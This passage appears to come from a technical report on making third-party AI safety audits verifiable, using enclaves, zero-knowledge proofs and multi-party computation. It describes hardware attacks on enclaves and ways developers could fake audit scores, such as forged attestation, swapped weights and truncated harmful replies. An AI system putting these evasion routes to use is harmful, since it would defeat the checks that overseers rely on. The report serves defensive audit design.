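| Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP | Secrecy, integrity and attestation | Control of the host's software | None | Firmware updates |
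| DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all on DDR5 | Integrity of memory; on TDX, also secrecy and attestation | One brief visit, plus control of the host's software | $159 | Out of scope |

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports a separate problem with how clients tie an enclave's attestation report to an encrypted connection. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of doing this, and all of them allowed an attacker to divert the connection. An auditor could therefore verify a genuine enclave but encrypt the questions for another machine. The affected systems include Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp. Neither PySyft nor Google's enclave service is among those named, but the design by Trask and colleagues also depends on tying the report to the connection.

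### Why the chip makers won't fix it

Intel and AMD don't dispute the physical attacks. Intel says it stated in 2021 that its server memory encryption offers only limited secrecy, and no integrity, against someone with physical access to the machine. It does not plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains this position after a physical attack reached the company's newer chips. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

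An update can't fix this weakness on existing chips. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that new microcode can't change the encryption engine. They also report that Intel gave up stronger protections when it raised the amount of memory an enclave could encrypt from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. Large models need that extra memory to run inside an enclave.

The chip makers' position is consistent, but it leaves out protection that many customers think they are buying. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that the technology is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider. Audit research sometimes adopts the same exclusions. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting to the properties of generative models on TDX and NVIDIA's H100, excludes attacks that place a device on the memory bus or physically swap the GPU. A developer that attests to its own model on its own servers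 could carry out either attack.

### A forged report and a leaked page

A standard 4-kilobyte page of memory holds about 700 words of test questions or 2,000 two-byte weights. A model with 30 billion weights fills about 15 million pages, so someone who can read a few of them gets only a fragment of the model, and the audit's result is still true.

If the host forges an attestation report, the signature and hashes pass the auditor's checks, and the auditor sends all the questions to a machine where the host can read them. The host can also run a different model from the one it agreed to test, or make up the score. If the audit publishes a signed score, as Schnabl and colleagues propose, customers and regulators will accept the false score too.

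A stolen attestation key affects more than one audit, because its holder can keep signing reports and outsiders cannot tell which of that processor's earlier reports are genuine. A memory leak becomes this serious when the leaked page contains the key, as it did in WireTap and TEE.fail.

### Who runs the machine

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025), security expert Bruce Schneier writes that enclaves are appealing because they separate the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. An audit can give one party more than one of these roles, and the consequences depend on who hosts the test.

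| Host | What a successful attack would give it | Main reason to try |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The auditor's questions and scoring code, and the power to fake the result | A bad score could delay a release |
| Auditor | A permanent copy of the weights | The weights are valuable to thieves, rivals and governments |
| Neutral cloud | Both sides' secrets | Little interest in the score, but a thief could take everything at once |

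The developer is the most worrying host for an audit because it already controls the software, employs the technicians and chose the server. An outsider using DDRop would need to take over a server's software and then get past a data centre's guards. The developer can prepare the machine weeks ahead with nobody from outside watching. Beyond that, it needs only a few hundred dollars in parts and an engineer who can follow the published research. The DDRop forgery also suits this situation well, since it makes the host's own rogue machine pass for the agreed one.

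In the Gemini pilot, Google hosted the hardware and also checked the attestation reports. The TDX machine in AVERI's run would be on Intel's list of chips affected by TEE.fail. A host willing to tamper with its own hardware therefore wouldn't need the chip maker's help to cheat. There is no evidence that Google tampered with its hardware, and one of its researchers helped discover DDRop.

If the auditor hosts the enclave, the developer carries the risk. The auditor gains little by faking attestation to change a score, because it could misreport the result instead. But a single successful attack by one of its employees or an intruder would leak the weights permanently. Developers therefore have a strong reason to insist on hosting the enclave themselves, although that protects the auditor least.

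A neutral cloud provider has no direct motive to cheat, so either side would have to bribe or infiltrate it. De Meulemeester and colleagues list other threats, including rogue technicians, hardware tampering during delivery, and government-compelled access. A cloud company may also be less neutral than it looks. Amazon and Google, for example, both rent out enclaves and own stakes in Anthropic.

### What reviewers found in GPU enclaves

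*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, by the security firm CENSUS, examined Intel TDX together with NVIDIA H100s on Google's A3 machines, the type AVERI used. It found that attestation and isolation worked as intended, but it listed several weaknesses. One is that customers can't get the source code of the firmware that starts the virtual machine. Attestation lets them confirm that the firmware is the expected version, but they can't know everything it does.

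CENSUS also found no way to revoke keys stored inside a virtual machine. That matters less in an audit whose enclave shuts down within hours, because the keys disappear with it. CENSUS's other main concern was that parts of the process go through vendor-run services, so a customer has to trust those as well as the chips.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* is a study of the H100's protection by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University. Most of the relevant software is closed, so the researchers had to piece together the design from patents, presentations and intercepted messages between components. An NVIDIA talk and the company's patents were inconsistent about which part of the GPU produces the attestation report. The researchers reported their security findings to NVIDIA. They could test only one GPU at a time, so the study doesn't show how well the protection holds across the many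 GPUs a large model needs.

They also warn that anyone who breaks into the enclave on the main processor undermines the GPU's protection, because that enclave configures the GPU and holds the code and data before they reach it. Physically reading the H100's own memory would be much harder, since probing it could destroy the silicon. The weights are therefore probably most exposed in the server's main memory, on their way to the GPU.

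### The case for using enclaves anyway

Defenders of enclaves can point out that most of these attacks require physical access to the server. Large cloud providers guard their data centers, and a remote tenant can't attach a device to a server. SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD did not seem concerned about Battering RAM because it requires physical access. A physical attack is also always deliberate, whereas a developer could log an auditor's prompts by accident.

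Patches help against software attacks. AMD issued firmware updates for Fabricked, and an auditor can refuse any machine that runs an older version. That check would not have stopped TEE.fail, which worked on a server with the latest updates. Repeating the test on another maker's chips, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest, adds little protection if the same host has physical access to both machines, because DDRop affects both Intel and AMD.

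Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, announced that customers of Google's enclave service can have Intel verify attestation reports instead of Google. This protects an auditor if Google's checking service approves a machine that should fail. Intel's check would probably not detect a report signed with a stolen key or one that DDRop altered before signing, because both would have valid signatures.

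The most useful additional safeguards concern the machine's location. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a processor is in a secure cloud facility, or accepting only specific processors known to be in safe places. Intel says that platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. An auditor could add a contract with penalties, and inspect and seal the server before the test. But an inspection can't show whether someone had already copied the processor's key, so the auditor would need to know the machine's history or supply a new machine.

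Auditors would make tampering harder by choosing at random which processor must produce the report. If a developer had altered five of its 200 servers, the chosen processor would be in an altered server 2.5% of the time. Altering all 200 with DDRop would cost about $32,000 in parts, which is little for a large company, but it would involve more staff and be harder to hide.

### Which audits can rely on an enclave

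An enclave on a large commercial cloud seems secure enough for a private industry benchmark on a model that is already on sale, as in AVERI's test. Few people would risk a fraud case to get the questions, and if they leak, the benchmark's owner has to write new ones.

An audit that decides whether a developer may release a model needs stronger safeguards, because the developer would have much more to gain from a false score. A third party with no stake in the company should run the machine, and the auditor should know exactly which processor it uses and who has had access to it. Networks that accept any computer with a valid attestation report are unsuitable, because the computer's owner can spend as long as they like tampering with it.

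Current enclaves are too weak to be the main protection for classified questions about pathogens or for the weights of a developer's strongest unreleased model. In those cases, the auditor and the developer would both need staff in the same guarded building, watching the server from delivery to shutdown. A developer can also prove a score mathematically, without asking anyone to trust a chip, but these proofs don't hide the auditor's questions.

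## Zero-knowledge proofs of evaluation results

A developer that hosts its own audit in an enclave can tamper with the chip and fake the score. If it publishes a zero-knowledge proof with the score instead, anyone can check the score, no matter who owns the machine that computed it, and a false score would almost certainly fail the check.

### From a model to a circuit

The developer starts by publishing a commitment to its weights. It cuts the weights into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one value is left, forming a Merkle tree. Changing any weight changes the final value, so the developer can't swap the model later. To open one block out of a million, it supplies only the block and about 20 hashes. A hiding commitment also mixes in random data, so nobody can confirm a guess about the weights by hashing the guess.

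The developer then proves a statement about those weights. For a benchmark with questions *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, correct answers *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and a claimed score of *s*, the statement is:

There are weights *W* such that Commit(*W*) = *C*, and the model's answer *f*(*W*, *x*ᵢ) equals *a*ᵢ for exactly *s* of the *n* questions.

Everyone knows the commitment *C*, the questions, the answers and the score. Only the developer knows *W*.

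Proof systems work with additions and multiplications of whole numbers, so the developer rewrites the model as a long list of such steps, called a circuit. Matrix multiplications convert easily. For other functions, such as the one that turns a model's scores into probabilities, the developer uses a table of precomputed values and proves that every value used is in the table. Solberg (2026) describes *Sable*, a proof system from the company MoonMath.ai, and counts about 700 billion look-ups when Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, processes one text of 16,384 tokens.

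The numbers in a circuit wrap around at a large prime, like the hours on a clock. If the prime were 7, 3 × 5 = 15 would wrap to 1, and a dishonest developer could claim that 3 × 5 is 1. Sable's prime is 2,130,706,433, and the developer also has to prove that the numbers in each step are too small to wrap.

### Checking a multiplication without redoing it

A language model spends most of its effort multiplying matrices. Suppose the developer claims that *W* × *X* = *Y*, where

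*W* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], *X* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], *Y* = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

A verifier can pick a vector *r* = (1, 2), treat it as a column, and multiply both sides by it on the right:

- *Xr* = (5 × 1 + 6 × 2, 7 × 1 + 8 × 2) = (17, 23)
- *W*(*Xr*) = (1 × 17 + 2 × 23, 3 × 17 + 4 × 23) = (63, 143)
- *Yr* = (19 × 1 + 22 × 2, 43 × 1 + 50 × 2) = (63, 143)

The two results match, so the claim passes this test, which is known as Freivalds' algorithm. The test saves no work on matrices this small, but for matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, full multiplication takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers, while the test takes three million.

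The developer must not know the vector in advance. If it expected (1, 2), it could change the second row of *Y* to (45, 49), which also gives 143. With (1, 3), the true row gives 193 and the false one 192, so the check catches the error. The false row differs from the true one by (2, −1), so it passes the check only if 2*r*₁ − *r*₂ = 0. For any *r*₁, only one value of *r*₂ satisfies that equation. If the verifier draws *r*₂ at random from 2.1 billion numbers, the error has about a one in 2.1 billion chance of passing. The same argument works for matrices of any size.

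The verifier doesn't need to be online to choose the vector. Using the Fiat–Shamir transform, the developer can compute it by hashing everything it has committed to so far, including *Y*, so any change to *Y* changes the vector unpredictably. A dishonest developer could still try false values of *Y* until one produced a vector that let it pass, so practical systems draw vectors from much larger ranges. Solberg puts the chance of a false proof passing at about 2⁻¹⁰³.

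Large systems apply the same idea to whole layers of a model. They turn each table of numbers into a polynomial and compare two polynomials at a random point, because different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points.

### Hiding the weights

The matrix check is not zero-knowledge, since the verifier used *W* to do it. Keeping *W* private and sending only the product *W*(*Xr*) would not be enough either. If the first row of *W* is (*a*, *b*), a verifier who knows *X* and *r* learns from the check above that 17*a* + 23*b* = 63. A second check with *r* = (1, 0) gives 5*a* + 7*b* = 19, and the two equations give *a* = 1 and *b* = 2.

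Sable has this weakness on a larger scale. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. A 500-question test with one proof per question would reach that number on its 40th run. Solberg therefore recommends the current version of Sable only for open models.

A zero-knowledge system masks the values the verifier sees by adding random numbers that the developer committed to earlier. If the developer sent 63 plus a secret random number, every total would be equally likely whatever the weights were, and the verifier could still check that the masked values were consistent with each other. Formally, a proof is zero-knowledge if someone without the weights, but able to choose the random challenges, could have produced a transcript that looks the same.

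### The first demonstrations

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied zero-knowledge proofs to evaluation scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. They used zkSNARKs, a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short, quick to check and needs no live exchange with the verifier. The developer proves that the model produced its outputs on a public dataset, then packages the proofs into an attestation that a model with fixed, private weights reaches a stated accuracy or fairness score. The researchers demonstrated the method on a sample of real-world models.

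EZKL makes a toolkit for zero-knowledge proofs, but the toolkit was a poor fit for language models. According to *NanoZK* (2026), which presents a rival system, EZKL's proof for part of one transformer layer grew past 14 megabytes at a width of 512 (the length of the list of numbers the model keeps for each token), and the toolkit then ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine. Even the smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768.

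*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes ZKAUDIT, which also covers training. The developer publishes hashes of its training data and weights, and proves that training a model of known architecture on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then request any function of the data and weights, and the developer returns the result with a proof that it computed the function correctly. The trials used image classifiers and simple recommender systems.

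With ZKAUDIT, an auditor could check whether a public benchmark's questions appear word for word in the training data. This would help detect contamination, though it would miss paraphrased questions. Proving training takes far more computation than proving a score, because the proof has to cover every update to the weights. ZKAUDIT also reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the training data.

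### The cost of proving a language model

As of November 2026, the largest language model with a full zero-knowledge proof of its output appears to be Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with about 400 billion weights. Anthropic and academic partners produced the proof with FlashProve, which Anthropic released on 2 November. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

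| System | Model | Weights | Tokens | Proving time | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve, on a processor | GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 16 | 104 seconds | 6.5 |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 13 billion | 2,048 | About 15 minutes | 0.4 |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 1,000 | 14.3 hours | 51 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | 0.023 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 1,024 per request | About 9 seconds per request | 0.009 |

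The hardware differs between rows, so the table gives only orders of magnitude. The DeepProve time comes from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), and the zkLLM time from *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024). The VerInf figure is Anthropic's, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Infobae also mentions the company Attestable, which claims 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but has not published its code.

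Some older estimates are much higher. Karvonen and colleagues cite an extrapolation that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply, but that figure assumes a separate proof for each token. One proof can cover the whole reply, as Sable's does, because a single pass over the prompt and the finished reply gives the model's prediction at every position.

Costs have still fallen quickly. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* called proofs for models with tens of billions of weights "computationally prohibitive". Seven months later, Help Net Security put FlashProve's cost at 72 to 94 times that of ordinary serving.

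That would be too much for a company answering millions of customers, but an audit needs far fewer answers. At FlashProve's speed, proving the answers to 500 multiple-choice questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 77 minutes on one GPU, after a one-off 39 minutes to commit to the weights. The auditor would download about 9 gigabytes of proofs and spend a little over two hours checking them on 24 processor threads. Sable would take longer, but at Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request, 500 requests would cost $32. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) also concludes that full proofs suit occasional audits better than continuous checking.

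FlashProve is further from the scale of the leading closed models than the 400 billion figure suggests. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so FlashProve has to prove only the 16 billion or so weights used for each token. A model that used ten times as many would take roughly 0.09 seconds per token if proving time grew in proportion. Solberg finds that FlashProve takes about as long as Sable per weight used. Maverick's weights take up about 200 gigabytes at 4 bits each, whereas *AViD Workshop 2026* puts the most powerful models at several terabytes.

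Text length is a more immediate limit. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, enough for a multiple-choice question but not for a test in which an agent works for hours and reads its own earlier output. The work needed for attention, in which each token refers back to earlier ones, grows with the square of the text length. At 16,384 tokens, attention makes up about half of Sable's work.

A paper may feature a large model whose inference nobody has fully proved. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents ZK-DeepSeek, a system built on a model with hundreds of billions of weights, but the benchmarks cover only selected components.

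### Cheaper proofs that check a sample

A prover can save work by committing to the whole computation and proving only parts that it can't predict. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) does this for randomly chosen layers and reports one run on Llama-2-70B, which has 80 layers. If a dishonest developer altered one layer and the verifier picked eight, the verifier would catch the change 10% of the time. If the developer swapped the whole model, every layer would be altered and the verifier would always catch it.

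*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes checking a model's computation by opening a random path through the network. Committing to the computation took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the computation of a 7-billion-weight Llama model. But each proof contains the weights along the path, so the method doesn't suit a closed model.

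*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, proposes checking random blocks of a model's computation while keeping its weights hidden. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the computation, or just under half of the words, and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch providers that save money by substituting a cheaper model, which changes nearly all of the computation. The settings are a bad fit for evaluation scores, because a developer can turn a wrong multiple-choice answer into a right one by changing a single token. A stricter setting that tolerates 10% would require more than six times as much checking and still allow a single-token change.

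### The proof covers an integer copy

Models normally compute with floating-point numbers, whose rounding can differ slightly from run to run. A circuit requires exact results, so FlashProve and Sable generate proofs for an integer version of the model.

FlashProve's version of the model doesn't write the same text as the 16-bit version. Solberg reports that their most likely next tokens differed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. One different token can change everything after it. Ticong writes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point serving with the integer model's choices, and none matched at every position.

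Benchmark scores change less. Solberg found that integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 on GSM8K. Small differences could still matter for a safety test, especially if only a few replies out of thousands are harmful. An audit of an integer copy leaves the same gap between the tested model and the original as an audit of a compressed copy in an enclave.

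The developer could close this gap by serving the integer version to customers, and Solberg wrote software to do so. With one user, it generated text as fast as a common 8-bit version of the same model. With 32 simultaneous users, it generated text at 79% of the 8-bit version's speed and took 2.7 times as long to process prompts. FlashProve-Next instead checks the ordinary floating-point computation within a rounding tolerance. Its proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights, took 450 seconds on a GPU.

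### Trust in the software

With a zero-knowledge proof, an auditor doesn't have to trust the chip maker or the cloud host, but the software can still have bugs. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's protocol correct in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The fast verifier that most people would use is ordinary C++ code. It agreed with a slower Lean verifier on every test proof, but Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, according to Help Net Security.

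A bug in the verifier would let a false score past the auditor. The prover has no machine-checked guarantees, so a bug there could leak the developer's weights, which the proofs are meant to hide. Infobae reports that FlashProve also doesn't hide the model's architecture, and that the time it takes to generate a proof could reveal something about the weights. Anthropic demonstrated FlashProve on Meta's open model, so the demonstration did not put Anthropic's own secrets at risk.

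### Who picks the questions, and who sees them

A valid proof shows that a score is correct for one set of weights and one list of questions. If the developer picks the list, it can choose a benchmark on which its model scores well or train the model on the questions beforehand, and the proof will still be valid.

An auditor can prevent a developer from training the committed model on the test questions by releasing new questions only after the developer publishes its commitment. The developer should commit to only one model, because otherwise it could prepare several and choose the one that scores best.

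The auditor also has to decide what counts as a complete reply. Solberg points out that FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter one. In a safety test, a developer could cut off a harmful answer after its harmless first sentence. The auditor could require every reply to end with the model's stop marker, which Sable's proofs check. Whoever grades free-text replies also needs to be trustworthy, unless the replies are public and others can regrade them.

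A proved score doesn't show that the committed model is the one customers use. Evaluators could check this by asking the company to prove a random sample of its live replies. At FlashProve's overhead, proving one reply in 1,000 would add 7% to 9% to the cost of serving. The company would also have to keep its replies and serve the integer version. Ticong reports that Anthropic has announced no plans to build FlashProve into its commercial services.

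The developer also has to see the questions, because it runs the model on them. It could commit to the questions, as ZKAUDIT does with training data, so that the public could check the score without reading them. But the developer could still train its next model on its copy, so the auditor would need new questions for every audit. Government questions about pathogens would be unsuitable for such a test because the developer would see them. Hiding questions from the developer requires a method in which neither side does the computing alone, such as secure multi-party computation.

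## Benchmarks run by secure multi-party computation

In secure multi-party computation, the developer and the auditor run the test together, each on its own machine. Neither machine ever holds the other side's secret in readable form, so the two sides don't have to trust a cloud host or a chip maker with it. But even the fastest published systems need about ten seconds to run a short question through a small language model, which an ordinary GPU does in a fraction of a second.

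### Multiplying two numbers that neither side reveals

Each side splits each of its secret numbers into two random-looking parts, called shares, keeps one and sends the other to the other side. If all the arithmetic wraps around at 101, a developer with a weight of 7 can pick 60 at random, keep it, and send the auditor 48, because 60 + 48 = 108, which wraps to 7. The auditor has an input of 5, one of the numbers that encode a question. It keeps 16 and sends the developer 90, because 16 + 90 = 106, which wraps to 5.

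To add the two secrets, each side adds its own shares without sending anything. To multiply them, the two sides need a Beaver triple, which is two random numbers and their product, here 3, 4 and 12. Somebody prepares the triple in advance and gives each side a share of each number, so neither side knows the numbers.

| | Developer's share | Auditor's share | Total, wrapped at 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
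| Weight | 60 | 48 | 7 |
| Input | 90 | 16 | 5 |
| First number of the triple | 70 | 34 | 3 |
| Second number of the triple | 50 | 55 | 4 |
| Their product | 20 | 93 | 12 |

The multiplication then takes three steps:

1. Each side subtracts its share of 3 from its share of the weight. The developer gets 91 and the auditor 14. They exchange these and add them, which gives 7 − 3 = 4.
2. They do the same with the input and the second number. The developer gets 40 and the auditor 62, which add up to 5 − 4 = 1.
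3. The product they want is (3 + 4) × (4 + 1) = 12 + 4×4 + 1×3 + 4×1 = 35. Both sides know the opened 4 and 1, so each can work out its share of this sum alone. The developer gets 20 + 4×50 + 1×70 + 4×1, which wraps to 92. The auditor gets 93 + 4×55 + 1×34, which wraps to 44. Together, 92 and 44 wrap to 35.

The auditor can't work out the weight from its share of 48 and the opened 4. Any weight from 0 to 100 fits a share of 48, since the developer's share could be anything, and the 4 is the weight minus a random number that the auditor doesn't know. Likewise, the developer can't work out the auditor's input from 90 and 1. Each multiplication needs a new triple. If the auditor's next input were 9 and the two sides reused the triple, the developer would see 5 instead of 1 and would know that the input had risen by 4.

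The two sides also have to keep the 35 split into shares, because a developer that saw it could divide by 7 and get the input. They use the shares in the next calculation and combine shares only at the end, to reveal the score.

An outside dealer who prepares the triples has to be trusted, because telling the auditor that the first number was 3 would reveal the weight. The two sides can instead make the triples themselves with heavier cryptography, but this takes more time and network traffic.

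### Why the non-linear steps are slow

Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which suits this method well. Other steps require a comparison, and one share alone doesn't reveal the size or sign of the secret. If shares add modulo 101 and results above 50 stand for negative numbers, shares of 60 and 48 make 7, while shares of 60 and 30 make 90, which stands for −11. The developer holds 60 in both cases, so it can't tell from its share whether the secret is negative. The two sides need a separate protocol to find that out without revealing the secret.

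A language model uses such comparisons to turn scores into probabilities, apply its activation functions and rescale values between layers. Rounding also requires them. If both sides store numbers to two decimal places, they compute 1.50 × 2.25 as 150 × 225 = 33,750, which represents 3.3750, and they have to cut the last two digits without seeing the number.

The fastest systems use function secret sharing. The two sides reveal to each other the secret plus a random mask, and each applies a prepared key to the masked number to get its share of the answer. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, measured an earlier system of this type, Sigma, on BERT-base, an older language model with about 110 million weights, and found that the non-linear steps and rounding took 56% of the running time. Their own system handles all such steps with the same two kinds of look-up, and they took 42% of its running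 time.

### TRUCE

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to private benchmarks. Its platform, built at Microsoft Research India, lets the owners of a model and a benchmark choose among five arrangements. Three rely on trusting one party each: the model's owner, the benchmark's owner or a third party. The fourth uses an enclave. The fifth uses EzPC, a multi-party computation system that runs on Sigma, and requires the two owners to trust each other only to follow the protocol.

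The team timed the last three arrangements on public models and datasets, using H100 GPUs:

| Model | Weights | Third party, per question | Enclave, per question | Multi-party computation, per question | Traffic for multi-party computation, per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 110 million | 0.0014 s | 0.0016 s | 1.3 s | 0.8 GB |
| Airavata (Hindi) | 7 billion | 0.0083 s | 0.0085 s | 12.2 s | 15 GB |
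| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 0.0530 s | 0.0535 s | 12.3 s | 39 GB |
| VGG16 (images) | 138 million | 0.00055 s | 0.00058 s | 0.33 s | 0.3 GB |

For Llama-2-7B, the enclave added about 1% to the running time, and multi-party computation took about 230 times as long as the enclave. The test for this model was LAMBADA, which requires predicting the last word of each of 5,153 passages. At these speeds, the test would take 17.6 hours by multi-party computation and less than five minutes in the enclave.

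Rajore and colleagues call the overhead "tractable", which is fair for an overnight run between two machines with a 24-gigabit link. Two organisations in different cities may have a much slower connection. At one gigabit, transferring 39 GB would take between two and a half and five minutes per question, depending on how evenly the two sides share the traffic. Running all of LAMBADA would then take more than a week.

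EzPC also requires both sides to know the model's architecture, which developers of closed models try to hide, and it assumes that both follow the protocol. In the worked example, a developer that added 1 to its final share would change the result from 35 to 36, and the auditor could not detect it. Some protocols catch this by attaching a secret check value to every share, which adds computation and communication. Without such a check, multi-party computation protects both sides' secrets, but the auditor still has to trust the developer not to alter the score.

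### Newer systems and homomorphic encryption

Ma and colleagues report what appears to be the fastest multi-party computation so far on a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B. Their system ran the model on a 64-token input in 10.6 seconds, compared with 12.5 seconds for Sigma on the same two GPUs. Each run also used 160 GB of single-use keys, generated beforehand in 6.6 seconds. The arithmetic is approximate, but in 13 comparisons on smaller models, the scores were within 0.6 points of those from ordinary inference.

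The 10.6-second figure probably underestimates the time an audit would take. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public unless stated otherwise, since their typical user wants to hide a prompt from two servers. Hiding the weights as well could add work. Ma and colleagues also project that BERT-base would take 3.4 seconds over a local network and 9.9 over a wide-area one, up from 1.1 on their test machine.

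Homomorphic encryption avoids the constant exchange of messages. The auditor encrypts the questions, the developer runs the model on the encrypted text, and the auditor decrypts the result. In a toy version, the auditor picks a secret number, 1,009, and hides the input 5 by adding a multiple of that number: 5 + 20 × 1,009 = 20,185. The developer multiplies this by its weight of 7 and returns 141,295. The auditor divides by 1,009 and keeps the remainder, 35, which is 5 × 7. This version is easy to break, so real schemes add random noise.

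In the scheme that most language-model systems use, each multiplication uses up part of the encrypted number's capacity. When little is left, the developer has to run a slow refresh called bootstrapping. *ENSI* (2025) reports that bootstrapping took 62.3% of the running time in an earlier system, NEXUS. Its own design merges the refresh with another step, which cuts that share to 1% for a model with 700 million weights.

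*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that spreads this work over several GPUs. Processing a 128-token encrypted prompt with Llama-3-8B took 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 21.6 seconds on eight newer GPUs. Sylph, a rival system, reportedly takes 20 seconds. Per input token, that is about as fast as the best multi-party result, though it takes eight GPUs instead of two. Sylph's code isn't public, but Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) have released what they believe is the first complete open-source system for the same model, described in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*.

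Writing a reply is much slower than reading a prompt. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) presents a system in which the server picks each new token under encryption, so the user can stay offline until the reply is finished. GPT-2 small took 544 seconds per token. Llama-3-8B is projected to need 26 minutes of bootstrapping per token, even when the system stores its earlier work. An auditor who stayed online could decrypt each token and send it back encrypted, which would reduce the server's work.

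In an audit that uses homomorphic encryption, the weights never leave the developer in any form, and the auditor needs to know little about the architecture. But the developer does all the computing, and the encryption does not show which model the developer ran.

### False inputs to an audit

A developer could also follow the protocol and still cheat by entering the weights of a model with stronger refusals than the one it sells. The two sides would then correctly compute the wrong model's score. Secrecy makes this easier because nobody else can inspect the weights the developer entered.

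An auditor could cheat in the same way, by showing a reviewer good questions and testing with bad ones. Rajore and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's owner publish a commitment to every question, and that a reviewer then pick some at random to inspect. If fewer than 95% of the questions were good, the chance that 100 random ones would all be good is less than 0.6%. The owner then has to prove that the committed questions are the ones used in the test.

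Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, built a system called Arc that makes such checks routine. It is meant for audits long after the event, such as when a bank customer wants to know whether a model unfairly refused her a loan. They argue that an audit shouldn't depend on anyone's honesty about the inputs, because it presupposes possible bad intent.

With Arc, the owners of the training data commit to it before training, and the system produces a commitment to the finished model. Each customer receives a prediction along with a receipt containing signed commitments to the training data, the model, the customer's input and the prediction. If the customer later requests an audit, all parties enter their originals again into a multi-party computation, which checks them against the receipt before calculating anything. If something doesn't match, the audit stops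 and identifies who entered it.

Arc checks each input by treating it as a polynomial, which avoids the many non-linear steps of recomputing a hash. Suppose the bank committed to a model with two weights, 7 and 3, which stand for 7*z* + 3*z*². The computers running the audit pick a random point, say 10, and calculate the polynomial's value there from their shares, using only additions and multiplications by known numbers. If numbers wrap around at 101, the true weights give 67. If the bank enters 7 and 4 instead, the result is 66, and the bank can't prove that its committed polynomial has that value. As in a zero-knowledge proof, a vastly larger range than 101 leaves a false input almost no chance of passing, and a random mask hides the weights.

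Lycklama and colleagues measured the overhead these checks add when three computers jointly train a model over a fast local network. Their figures for BERT are extrapolations.

| Model | Weights | Training | Added by Arc | Added by hashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income prediction | 3,000 | 119 seconds | 5 seconds | 545 seconds |
| Digit recognition | 431,000 | 123 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours |
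| Image recognition | 3.9 million | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours |
| BERT | 85 million | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days |

The checks add proportionally much more time to a single prediction, taking at least ten times as long as the prediction itself. They take from a few seconds to a few minutes. With hashing, one prediction by the 3.9-million-weight model took over thirty hours on a slow connection. The customer's receipt is 720 bytes, whatever the size of the model.

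A language model benchmark could use the same check once, when the developer loads the weights, and then run every question on the checked shares. If the time for the check grew in proportion to the model's size, it would take a few hours for a model with 8 billion weights. The three-computer protocols that the team tested also need at least two of the three operators to be honest, so the developer and the auditor would have to find a third party that sides with neither.

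Arc ties an audit to what the parties first committed to, so customers would still need receipts with the replies they receive to know that they are using the audited model.

### Where the method is practical now

Multi-party computation is already usable for short tests with one-token answers on models of up to about 8 billion weights. At the speed Ma and colleagues report, 500 multiple-choice questions of 64 tokens would take about an hour and a half, plus nearly an hour to generate 80 terabytes of keys, which the two sides could delete as they went. Homomorphic encryption would take about three hours on eight GPUs for questions twice as long. An auditor could also test a small safety filter this way, sending it secret questions about pathogens to see which ones it blocks. A filter the size of BERT would take seconds per question.

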